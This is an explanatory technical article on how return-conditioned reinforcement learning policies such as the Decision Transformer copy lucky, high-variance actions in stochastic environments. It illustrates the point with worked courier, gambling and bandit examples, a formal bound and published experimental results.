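# Imitation of lucky and high-variance strategies by return-conditioned policies in stochastic environments

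## How a policy is trained to reach a commanded return

A return-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions, learned from records of past behaviour, that takes the desired total reward as an input. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Most reinforcement learning methods look for the actions with the highest average total reward, whereas a return-conditioned policy learns which actions preceded a given total in the records and repeats them when that total is requested. Where chance affects the results, some of the high totals came from luck, so the policy copies gambles as well as skilful actions.

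Suppose a courier delivers parcels in a district on the far side of a railway line and earns one point for each parcel delivered before noon. Each morning is an episode, one complete run from start to finish. The points are rewards, and the morning's total is the return. The state is whatever matters for the next decision, here the van's position, the time and the parcels still in the van. A policy is how the courier chooses an action in each state.

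Only the choice of road matters much on this round. The ring road leaves time for 30 parcels every morning. At the level crossing, the courier delivers 40 parcels if the barrier is up, 30 if a passenger train is due, and 5 if a long goods train is passing. Suppose each of these three cases happens on a third of mornings and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. The crossing then has an expected return (the average over the environment's chance events) of 25 parcels, five fewer than the ring road. This environment is stochastic because the same action in the same state can lead to different results, whereas without the trains it would be deterministic.

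### Training and running

Training starts from recorded episodes. The behaviour that produced them is called the data policy, here a courier who picked each road half the time. For every step of every episode, the training program adds up the reward that followed and gives this total to a neural network together with the state. The network predicts which action the courier took, and training reduces its error. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the courier's recorded action as the right answer.

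The error measure is also ordinary. For numerical actions, such as a steering angle, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the squared difference between the recorded action and the network's output. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action, summed over all steps. Neither measure includes an estimate of how good an action is on average.

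To run the policy, an operator sets a command, such as 40 parcels for a delivery van. At each step until the episode ends, the network receives the current command and the state and outputs an action. The program subtracts each reward from the command, so after the van delivers 12 parcels, the remaining target, called the return-to-go, is 28.

Because only rewards are subtracted from the target, bad luck in a stochastic environment does not lower it. A courier who sits at the barrier until eleven still has all 40 parcels to deliver. A negative reward raises the remaining target. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem in a lunar-landing game. They capped the target at the highest return they thought the game allowed, because the network could otherwise receive commands that were impossible to satisfy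 from any state.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

The method goes back to three reports from December 2019. One of them, *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), named the method "upside down" because it takes reward as an input, whereas ordinary methods predict reward as an output. The commands had the form "get so much reward within so much time". The part of a recorded trial between any two moments shows how to obtain the reward it contains, so one trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples.

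Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm. They started with episodes of random actions, kept the best episodes so far, and trained the network on them. They then drew new commanded returns from a range between the mean return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The agent ran new episodes under these commands, the new episodes were added to the stored ones, and the cycle repeated. On the lunar-landing game, the return a trained agent obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with the commanded return.

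The third report, *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), gives the clearest reason to expect this to work. An action that led to a mediocre return is a poor example for an agent trying to get the most reward, but a good example for an agent trying to get exactly that return, so every record can be used for training. This reasoning assumes that whatever preceded a return is a good way of getting it, which may not hold when the return was due to luck. Kumar and colleagues also tried conditioning on the advantage, the amount by which a return exceeded the average from the same state. That version worked better but required learning a separate estimate of the average. Both versions still performed far worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

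*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the approach popular. It trained a transformer, the network architecture behind large language models, on sequences of remaining targets, states and actions, much as a language model is trained on words. The training was offline, so the network learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes and could not try out actions of its own. The paper mainly compared this approach with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method that estimates the expected return of each action, deliberately on the low side where there is little data, and prefers actions with higher estimates.

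On simulated walking robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. It roughly matched CQL on three of four Atari games. In a puzzle where the agent must pick up a key early on and earns its only reward at a door much later, it succeeded 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, compared with 13.3% for CQL. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers approaches of this kind alongside offline learning.

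In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a plain imitator, which receives no command, on only the tenth of the data with the highest returns. Its average score over eight of the robot datasets was 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. So when data is plentiful, commanding a high return gives roughly the same result as copying the best episodes. That is sensible if the best episodes were also the most skilful.

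The inventors saw the difficulty. In the June 2020 revision of his report, Schmidhuber warns of a network "misled by a few lucky past experiences" and suggests averaging the rewards that followed the same action in the same state, then using this average as the command. He adds that when chance also affects the next state, calculating the averages requires dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of expected returns that traditional methods use. Srivastava and colleagues caution that in a stochastic environment the records contain examples that can fulfil a command but are not guaranteed to be the best way to fulfil it. Chen and colleagues left stochastic settings to future work and suggested that one might condition on a whole distribution of returns.

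### The formula

Exactly what the trained policy does follows from a few lines of probability. Write *s* for the state, *a* for an action and *g* for the return that follows. The probability that the data policy takes *a* in *s* and that *g* then follows can be worked out in two orders. Starting from the action, it is P(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Starting from the return, it is P(g | s) × P(a | s, g). The two products are equal, and dividing by P(g | s) gives Bayes' rule:

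P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The network learns to predict the left side. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that perfect training on unlimited data produces exactly this policy. P(a | s) is how often the data policy took the action. P(g | s, a) is the chance that the action led to the commanded return when the data policy made the later choices. P(g | s) is the overall chance of that return from that state. It is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

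When there are only a few states and actions, counting can replace the network. Srivastava and colleagues write the same quantity as a fraction. They take all the records that start in a given state and reach a given return, and find the share that began with a given action. The data below cover 300 of the courier's mornings.

| Road | Mornings | 40 parcels | 30 parcels | 5 parcels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
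| Ring road | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Level crossing | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

When the policy is given the command 40, it takes the crossing with certainty, because the courier's fifty best mornings reached that return and all of them went over the crossing. The formula gives the same result, (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/6) = 1. The policy then delivers 25 parcels on average, fewer than the 30 it would have delivered by the ring road and the 27.5 averaged by the original courier, who chose either route with equal probability.

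More data would not help, because 300 million mornings would show the same proportions. The formula weighs an action by how often it preceded the commanded return and ignores the other returns that followed the same action. The fifty mornings with the goods train are in the training set, but they are labelled 5, so the policy does not use them when the command is 40. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the failure on a small gambling task and describes it as a problem of unrealistic dynamics. The barrier is always up on the mornings with 40 parcels. No way of driving could produce such a run of mornings on the real road, so it makes little sense to treat them as the work of an expert.

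### Why the benchmarks hid it

This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where a sequence of actions that reached a return once will reach it again from the same starting point. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests for offline learning are deterministic or nearly so. They name the walking robots of MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the Atari games, which together supplied most of the evidence for the Decision Transformer. Good scores on these tests are evidence that the network can find and reproduce successful behaviour, but little evidence of how it handles luck, because the tests contained so little of it.

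Srivastava and colleagues chose their test commands on the assumption that a return seen before can probably be achieved again, which they defend as reasonable for many practical problems. They suggest that mild randomness may do little harm because the agent sees the state it has actually reached and can correct its course. This seems right for a robot that stumbles slightly, but it doesn't help a courier already stuck behind a goods train, because a single decision has already fixed the delay. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the achieved return can fall short of the commanded one. The bound shrinks to zero as the environment approaches determinism, provided that the commanded return occurs in the data. Paster and colleagues list driving a car, holding a conversation and navigating an unknown place as tasks that are too random for this approach.

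### Luck and variance

Describing all this as a taste for risk confuses two faults that have different remedies. Counting on luck means expecting a better result than the action gives on average. The policy with the command 40 does this, because the crossing is worth only 25. Indifference to variance means accepting wide swings around a correct average.

If the command stays at 30, the policy still takes the crossing on a quarter of mornings, because the crossing was used on 50 of the 200 mornings with 30 parcels.

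- Let the goods train be longer, so that the courier behind it delivers nothing. The crossing's average falls from 25 to about 23. The policy still takes it on a quarter of mornings, whereas a value-based method would mark it down.
- Now let the mornings with the barrier up bring 45 parcels as well. The average is back at 25, with wider swings than at the start. The policy again does not change, but this time neither does the value-based method, since it compares averages and the average is what it was.

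A method that estimates expected returns correctly therefore accounts for luck, but it may do nothing about variance. Whether variance matters depends on how bad a bad morning can be. If only parcel deliveries are at stake, the average is probably all that anyone cares about, but it would be a poor way to judge a shortcut that occasionally wrecks the van.

### Asking for less

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes commanding the highest reward as the normal way to run a return-conditioned policy. If this leads the policy to imitate lucky strategies, the obvious response is to command a lower reward, which one might expect to produce more modest behaviour. Two older ideas make this approach attractive.

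A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets a set standard, without seeking the best. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the idea to Herbert Simon's work in 1955.

What the standard applies to affects how much variance the agent will accept. In Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the standard is a level of expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. One reader objected that an agent with a target of nine paperclips would then be content with a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 of them. The average is ten, which meets the target, although the agent will almost certainly end up with none. If every outcome is capped at nine paperclips before the average is taken, the gamble is worth almost nothing. The agent in the objection calculates the average correctly, so it accepts the gamble because it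 is indifferent to variance, not because it expects to be lucky.

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q* of a trusted base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which presents Jessica Taylor's proposal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution.

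A return-conditioned policy with a moderate command resembles both, since the operator settles for a good enough return and the policy reweights recorded behaviour. It is an open question whether a moderate command is also safe, because it may make the gambles rarer without removing them. For the courier, lowering the command from 40 to 30 raises the average from 25 parcels to 28.75, but the van still goes over the crossing one morning in four.

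## A three-action gambling task

The gambling task of Paster and colleagues is about as easy a test of a moderate command as one could design. Each episode is a single choice among three actions, so there is no long plan to learn and no early mistake to recover from. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles with even odds, which Paster and colleagues picture as slot machines. The small gamble pays 1 or −6, and the big gamble pays 5 or −15. The data policy picks each action a third of the time, so 600 typical episodes look like this:

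| Action | Episodes | Paid 5 | Paid 1 | Paid −6 | Paid −15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Big gamble | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −5 |

The safe action has the highest average reward, and its reward never varies. It gives as much as the small gamble does on a win, so even someone who enjoys risk has no reason to choose the small gamble.

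### A command of 1

Of the 600 episodes, 300 ended with a return of 1. The safe action produced 200 of them and the small gamble 100. A policy trained on these records and given the command 1 therefore takes the safe action two times in three and the small gamble one time in three. Bayes' rule gives the same shares: (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3 for the safe action and (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3 for the gamble. The average return is

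2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The safe action alone would have brought in 1 every time.

A return of 1 is a modest command, since it is both the most common return in the data and the median, and is well below the highest prize. One action guarantees it, so an operator who knew all the payoffs would probably choose this command. The policy conditioned on it does better than the data policy, which averages −2.17, but it still loses money on average, even though it could win every round by always choosing the action that guarantees a return of 1.

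The policy is also worse than the safe action at the narrower task of hitting its target, reaching a return of 1 in five episodes out of six rather than in all of them. A third of the records that Kumar and colleagues would count as good examples of reaching exactly 1 are poor ones, because they come from the small gamble, which reaches 1 only half the time. Nothing in the records labelled 1 distinguishes these from the rest.

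As with the courier's goods train, the size of the losses doesn't affect how often the policy takes the gamble. If the small gamble returned −600 on a loss instead of −6, the policy with the command 1 would still play it a third of the time, and its average return would fall to about −99.

The agent's mistake here is counting on luck. An agent that ignored variance but estimated the averages correctly would compare 1 with −2.5 and never gamble, so indifference to variance could not explain the choice. A satisficer that required an average of at least 1 would also have to choose the safe action.

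### A command of 5

Only the big gamble ever paid 5. A policy with this command takes it every time and averages −5, which is worse than choosing at random. The same calculation for each return in the data gives:

| Command | What the policy does | Average return | Chance of the commanded return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Big gamble always | −5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Safe action 2/3, small gamble 1/3 | −0.17 | 5/6 |
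| −6 | Small gamble always | −2.5 | 1/2 |
| −15 | Big gamble always | −5 | 1/2 |

The command is a poor control on this task, because the top and bottom rows describe the same policy. Only the big gamble ever produced the best recorded result or the worst, −15, so an operator would get the same behaviour by asking for either.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general effect as a preference for actions with a high upper tail, meaning good best-case results, over actions with a high expectation. This fits the command 5, since the big gamble has the highest prize and the lowest average. It fits the command 1 less well, because the safe action and the small gamble have the same best case. The policy still plays the small gamble because that gamble sometimes returned 1.

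*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a different diagnosis, that the test for success does not match what the operator wants. Success conditioning means imitating only the actions from episodes that passed a yes-or-no test, such as "did this episode return exactly 5?" The policy improves on that test, since the data policy gets a 5 in one episode out of six and the policy given the command 5 gets it in one out of two. But the average return, which is presumably what the operator cares about, drops from −2.17 to −5.

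The command 1 improves both measures, raising the chance of a 1 from one half to five sixths and the average return by two points. So the diagnosis explains well why the command 5 does worse than the data policy, but it explains less well why the command 1 falls so far short of the best available policy. A return of 1 is a reasonable target, and the safe action always achieves it. But imitation only shifts the data policy towards actions that more often produce a 1, so the resulting policy still gambles some of the time.

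### What happened when the task was run

Paster and colleagues collected 100,000 steps of random play, which here means 100,000 episodes, and trained each method three times from different random seeds. The figures are the best average return each method reached once the command had been tuned:

| Method | Average return | Spread over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 | 0.24 |
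| Conservative Q-Learning | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ESPER | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's own fix, ESPER, trains the policy on an estimated average return instead of the return that actually occurred. Replacing the transformer with a plain neural network gave a score of −0.05, so the architecture is not the cause of the failure.

The Decision Transformer's score is a little better than the calculated −0.17, but the difference is well within chance variation. Single-episode scores under this policy have a standard deviation of about 2.6, because most episodes score 1 and a sixth score −6. The average over 100 test episodes would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Reporting only the best command's score also biases the result slightly upward.

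CQL's perfect score deserves limited weight because the task is easy. A method only has to keep a separate average for each of three actions, with more than 30,000 records for each, and almost any method that estimates averages would succeed. The comparison does establish that the records contain enough information to find the best action, even though the Decision Transformer still gambled with the same records.

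We also can't tell from the score whether CQL would avoid dangerous gambles. The safe action has both the highest average and the lowest variance, so a method that ignores variance will choose it. If the big gamble's prize were 20 instead of 5, its average would rise to 2.5, and a method that compares averages would play it every time, losing 15 in half the episodes. The return-conditioned policy with the command 1 would behave exactly as before, so it would probably be the safer of the two.

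Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, ran a harsher version in which an opponent chose the outcome of each gamble. Both sides played at random during data collection, so the data had the same proportions as before. In the test, the opponent always chose the losing outcome, which made the small gamble worth −6 and the big one −15.

The experiment tested whether an operator could get safe behaviour just by commanding the highest return that some action guarantees against any opponent. This had worked in another small game. In the gambling task that return is 1, and the Decision Transformer could not reach it consistently over ten seeds. It did worse as the commanded return approached 5, because it chose the big gamble more often.

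By the formula, a policy that plays the small gamble a third of the time would average −1.33 against this opponent. Tang and colleagues describe the trained model as equally likely to choose the small gamble or the safe action, which would average −2.5. Either the description is imprecise or the training was imperfect. In both cases, the policy gambled even though it was given the right command.

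### Why more data does not help

More episodes would barely change these proportions, as in the courier example. About 50,000 of the 100,000 episodes have a return of 1, and the gamble's share of those would vary by only about 0.2 percentage points between datasets of this size. Paster and colleagues state that the method fails on this task "even with infinite data".

A more accurate network would not help either, because minimizing the training error does not maximize the return. Among the episodes with a return of 1, a network that assigns probability two thirds to the safe action and one third to the gamble has an average negative-logarithm error of 0.64, the lowest possible. A network that assigned 99% to the safe action would earn an average return of 0.97 when run, but its training error would be 1.54. Training therefore moves the network away from the better policy and towards gambling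 a third of the time.

Only records with different proportions would change the result. These could come from another data policy, or from the trained policy's own episodes if it were retrained on them.

Given the command −6, the same network always plays the small gamble. It has therefore learned which action leads to that loss, but this does not affect its choice when the command is 1.

Xu, Tajaddodianfar and Allison (2024), in *Improving Reward-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Armed Bandits using Normalized Weight Functions*, studied one-step choices in which each action either succeeds or fails. They subtracted the probabilities the policy gives each action when commanded to fail from those it gives when commanded to succeed, then set negative results to zero and rescaled. In an illustrative problem with ten actions and 1,000 random trials, the policy commanded to succeed had an expected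 success rate of 13.1%, compared with 8.2% for random choice. The subtraction raised this rate to 15.7%.

The same trick solves the gambling task if the operator picks the right pair of commands. The policy for 1 plays safe two thirds of the time and otherwise takes the small gamble, and the policy for −6 always takes the small gamble. Subtracting the second policy from the first leaves only the safe action with a positive weight. But for tasks with more than two possible rewards, Xu and colleagues propose subtracting the policy for the lowest reward from the policy for the highest. Here those rewards are −15 and 5, which produce identical policies, so every action gets a weight of zero. To choose a better pair, the operator would need to know that the small gamble yields −6 when it loses, and an operator who knew that would have little need for the trick.

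### Taking the likeliest action

The policy gives the safe action twice the probability of gambling, and it gambles only because the program samples its action from the network's probabilities. Always taking the most likely action would therefore avoid the gamble in this task.

A milder version is to lower the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely actions. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales, so odds of two to one become four to one. The gamble's share falls to 20% and the average return rises to 0.3. At 0.25, the odds are sixteen to one and the average return is about 0.79. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always takes the likeliest action and its average return approaches 1, the best possible.

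The reply works on Paster and colleagues' version of the task because the policy that generated their data happened to choose the safe action often enough.

Suppose instead that the data came from people who mostly gambled. They chose the safe action 10% of the time and each gamble 45% of the time, with the payoffs unchanged. In 1,000 episodes, the safe action would produce 100 returns of 1 and the small gamble 225. The small gamble now has 69% of the weight under the command 1, and the policy averages −1.42 when the program samples normally. Lowering the temperature makes this worse:

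| How the program picks the action | Original data: average | Mostly gambling data: average |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | −0.17 | −1.42 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.92 |
| Always the likeliest | 1 | −2.5 |

The small gamble reaches 1 half the time and the safe action always does, so the safe action has the greater weight only if the data policy chose it more than half as often as the small gamble. When the two gambles are equally common, the data policy must have chosen the safe action more than a fifth of the time. Below that, lowering the temperature makes the agent choose the wrong action more consistently.

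This matters because operators who train on existing records rarely get to choose the data policy and may not know it well. Records from a casino would presumably look more like the second dataset than the first. An operator also cannot use the network's confidence to tell which side of the line the data are on, because it is similar in both cases, with a weight of 69% on the gamble in one and 67% on the safe action in the other.

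One could go further and divide each action's weight by how often the data policy took it, so that the weight depends only on the action's probability of producing the commanded return. For a return of 1, that probability is 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the small gamble, so the safe action would be the most likely in either dataset. This is an improvement, but it requires an estimate of the data policy, which will be unreliable for actions that are rare in the data.

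Neither a lower temperature nor a correction for habit changes the policy at command 5. The big gamble is the only action that ever returned 5, so it has all of the weight, and neither adjustment can shift weight to an action that has none.

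## Two-armed bandits in which the better arm is rarely tried

In the gambling task, each gamble was as uncertain as a coin toss, but many real actions are far more predictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound that partly supports the idea that a return-conditioned policy becomes reliable as chance plays a smaller part. They also constructed three small examples in which the policy still fails to achieve the commanded return. The examples are bandits, tasks in which each episode is a single choice. The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the actions arms.

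### A bound for nearly deterministic environments

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it describes the method at its best. It limits how far the average return can fall short of the command:

command − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so H is also the highest possible return.
- ε (epsilon) measures randomness. Every action in every state has one standard reward and one standard next state, and ε is the highest chance of anything else happening.
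- α (alpha) is the share of recorded episodes that ended with the commanded return. If episodes can start in several states, the share must be at least α for each of them.

The starting state can vary at random without adding to ε. The theorem also requires the usual subtraction of each reward from the command.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and half the records have the commanded return. In a one-step episode, the policy then falls short by at most 0.01 × (2 + 2) = 0.04 points on average. With ten steps the limit is 4 points out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps it is 400 points, which is uninformative because only 100 are possible. The limit grows with the square of the episode's length because a longer episode has more steps at which something unusual can happen and more reward to lose when it does.

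If ε is 0 and the command is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal, provided that this return occurs in the data. In the gambling task with the command 1, however, ε and α are both one half. The bound is then twice the full range of rewards, which is too loose to guarantee anything about the policy.

The bound is usually tighter for moderate commands, because middling returns tend to be more common in the data than exceptional ones, which makes α larger. But the bound compares the policy's return with the command, not with the best available return. A policy conditioned on a return of 3 that achieves 3 satisfies the bound, even if another policy could have achieved 9.

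The proof, unlike the theorem, also bounds how often the policy misses the command. It treats every episode whose return differs from the command, in either direction, as a loss of the full H points, so the fraction of episodes that miss is at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H. In the one-step case above, at least 96% of episodes would return exactly what the operator commanded. So with a common command in a nearly deterministic environment, the policy can rely little on luck, and returns far from the command should be rare.

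Rare but large losses can still make a policy perform badly. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so an operator must rescale larger amounts, and one severe accident widens the range to be rescaled. Suppose a courier can take either of two roads and earns 10 points on each trip, except that one trip in a hundred on the second road ends in a crash and a return of −2,000. The second road averages −10.1. If the data policy used both roads equally, a policy commanded to earn 10 points takes the second road 49.7% of the time and averages about zero.

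The conditions are very favourable, since the environment is 99% predictable, the commanded return is modest, and 99.5% of the recorded trips reached it. The theorem also holds, because it allows a shortfall of about 60 points on this scale. The policy again fails because it treats a lucky outcome as certain, as if the dangerous road always returned 10.

One precaution is to give the policy a second command that specifies a cost, such as the amount of damage. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such policies. The bound keeps its form, but α becomes the share of episodes with both the commanded return and the commanded cost. This share cannot be larger than the share of episodes with the commanded return, so the second command can only loosen the guarantee. Bai and colleagues warn that the policy may break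 its cost limit when the data contain few episodes that were both safe and successful. They add that training teaches the network to match the commanded cost, whereas the operator wants the cost to stay at or below that figure.

Commanding zero damage would change nothing in the two-road example, because the 99% of trips on the dangerous road that did no damage are the same trips that earned 10.

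### Why a rare command magnifies a little randomness

The term 1/α matters most when the commanded return is rare. A dataset might contain 10,000 one-step episodes, 100 of which had a non-standard result. If 5,000 episodes reached the commanded return, at most 100 of them, or 2%, did so by luck. If only 100 reached it, all of them may have been lucky, and the policy might learn only from lucky episodes even though 99% of the data are ordinary.

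Bayes' rule gives the same result. An action that does not normally produce the commanded return produces it with probability at most ε. The rule divides by α, the overall probability of that return, so these actions together receive at most ε/α of the policy's weight. This is nearly the whole proof for a single choice. The policy misses the commanded return if it picks one of these actions, or if it picks a suitable action and does not get that action's normal result.

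Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, illustrate the danger with two actions. One has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, while the other always gives 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always takes the gamble and averages 1. If the data policy chose each action half the time, one record in 200 has a return of 100, so ε/α is 2 and the theorem does not rule out a policy that relies entirely on luck.

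Half the records have a return of 10, and all of these come from the certain payment. Lowering the command from 100 to 10 therefore raises the average return from 1 to 10.

Longer episodes tend to make high returns even rarer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with episodes of H steps, in which the first action leads to one of two places. In the first place, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the data policy takes it only a tenth of the time. In the second, the right action earns half a point per step, and the data policy takes it half the time. After a wrong action in either place, the agent earns nothing more. Only the first place allows a return above H/2, and the data policy's chance of achieving one is at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for a twenty-step episode.

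Moderate commands do badly in this task because every whole-number command from 1 to H/2 makes the policy favour the poorer place, and each extra point multiplies the odds against the richer place by 2.5. The policy still delivers exactly the return it was asked for, as the theorem requires when ε = 0. The high returns depended on luck only because the data policy chose the right actions by chance, and a trained policy could have repeated those actions reliably.

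### A command that no policy can meet

The simplest of the three bandits has one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If ε is 0.1, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 pulls that arm and averages 0.1, which is 0.9 short of the commanded return. A tenth of the data has the commanded return, so the bound on the shortfall is 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 1.2. The actual shortfall is not far below that, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the example to show that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

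They also call the example "somewhat silly", since a policy with one option cannot choose badly. It is still useful because it shows how a missed command can be misread. An operator who asks for a return of 1 and gets 0.1 on average might conclude that the policy is gambling on a poor action, when no better action was available.

A moderate command does not help here. The arm returns 0.1 on average, but no single episode returns 0.1, so the data contain no episodes that match that command. With the command 0, the return exceeds the command in a tenth of the episodes, so no command reliably matches what the arm returns.

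### A command slightly too high

A second arm always pays 1 − ε, and the data policy tries each arm half the time. With ε at 0.1, a thousand episodes contain on average 500 payments of 0.9 from this arm, and 50 wins of 1 and 450 losses from the other.

Given the command 1, the policy always takes the gamble and averages 0.1, much worse than the data policy's average of 0.5. Given the command 0.9, it always takes the certain payment of 0.9. Lowering the command by a tenth therefore raises the average return from 0.1 to 0.9.

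A moderate command can hardly do better than this. It works because the gamble never pays 0.9, so every record with that return comes from the good arm. If the gamble's prize were 0.9 instead of 1, both arms could produce that return, as the safe action and the small gamble did in the earlier task. A policy given the command 0.9 would then gamble one time in eleven and average about 0.83.

The operator also has to find the right command. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes conditioning on the highest return in the data from the current state, so that the policy can combine the best parts of different episodes. In deterministic environments the method uses the recorded maximum, which makes sense there. In this bandit the recorded maximum is 1, and a policy conditioned on it would choose the gamble.

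A high percentile is a more cautious choice. Xu and colleagues, for example, suggest the 90th when rewards are continuous. Only 5% of the records here show a return of 1, so the 90th percentile is 0.9 and the policy chooses the certain arm. If ε is instead 0.3, the certain arm returns 0.7 and the gamble wins three times in ten. Then 15% of the records show a return of 1 and the 90th percentile is 1, so the policy gambles and averages 0.3 instead of 0.7. A percentile depends on both how often the data policy got lucky and what its actions are worth, so the rule will work on some datasets and fail on others.

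### No command in between

In the remaining example, both arms pay either 1 or 0. The better arm pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, but the data policy tries it with probability only ε. The worse arm pays 1 with probability ε, and the data policy tries it the rest of the time. With ε at 0.1, a thousand typical episodes look like this:

| Arm | Episodes | Paid 1 | Paid 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
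| Better arm | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Worse arm | 900 | 90 | 810 | 0.1 |

Each arm produced 90 of the 180 wins. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each arm half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the better arm would average 0.9. Conditioned on a return of 0, the policy chooses the better arm about 1% of the time and averages 0.11.

The data support only the commands 0 and 1. No episode returned 0.9, the better arm's true average, so if an operator asks for it, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A neural network would still output something, probably a blend of its behaviour at 0 and at 1. Nothing in the records would push it towards choosing the better arm more than half the time.

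*Waypoint Transformer* (2023) tested two return-conditioned methods on a walking robot whose recorded episodes came from a mediocre policy and an expert one, so the returns formed two clusters. Both methods generally missed target returns in the gap between the clusters. The cause is unclear, but it may be that the data contained few such returns. The task is nearly deterministic, so intermediate targets can be unreliable even when luck has little effect on returns.

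The policy splits its choices evenly between the arms because it gives the worse arm's 90 lucky wins the same weight as the better arm's 90 dependable ones. Indifference to variance cannot explain the split, because one arm's win rate equals the other's loss rate, which gives both arms the same variance, 0.09.

Making the environment more predictable doesn't help if the data policy also tries the better arm less often. With ε at 0.01, the better arm wins 99% of the time and the worse arm 1%, but 10,000 episodes contain 99 wins from each, so the policy still averages 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that return-conditioned methods find the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the command matches what the best policy achieves. This bandit nearly meets both conditions, so they are not sufficient. According to the theorem, the policy can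 still fail because the commanded return is rare. Its α is about 0.02, which gives a bound of roughly 0.53, close to the actual shortfall of 0.5.

The trained policy's split between the arms depends on how often the data policy tried each one. At an ε of 0.1, the better arm wins nine times as often as the worse one, but the data policy tries it a ninth as often, so the trained policy chooses each arm half the time. If the data policy had tried the arms equally, the trained policy would choose the better arm 90% of the time. If the data policy had tried the better arm in only 1% of episodes, the trained policy would choose it about 8% of the time, and its average return would be 0.17. Lowering the sampling temperature does not change an even split, because both arms are equally likely.

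### The experiment

Yang and colleagues ran this bandit with 1,000 recorded samples and five random seeds. They wrote *p* for the probability that the data policy tries the better arm, which pays with probability 1 − *p*, and varied it from 0.1 to 0.5. The set-up implies these averages:

| *p* | Data policy | Policy with the command 1 | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
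| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The experiment confirmed this. The return-conditioned policy chose the two arms with equal probability at every value of *p*, and so did an imitator trained only on the winning samples. The two methods are equivalent when returns are only 0 or 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for imitating the highest-return fraction of episodes as for conditioning on a return, so switching from one to the other does not protect against luck.

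Yang and colleagues propose Dichotomy of Control, a method that conditions the policy only on what the agent's actions determine, not on chance. Its average reward was close to the better arm's at every value of *p*.

The return-conditioned policy does improve on its data. At a *p* of 0.1, it raises the average return from 0.18 to 0.5. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that exact imitation of successes cannot lower the success rate, which in this bandit is the average return. The operator's test for success is therefore exactly right, unlike the command 5 in the gambling task, but the policy's average return is still 0.4 below the better arm's. An operator who only checked whether training had improved on the old behaviour might not notice this shortfall.

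The data are sufficient to identify the better arm. With about 100 tries of that arm, the estimate of its average has a standard error of 0.03, far smaller than the gap of 0.8 between the arms. The conditioned policy again makes no use of the losses, where the arms differ most.

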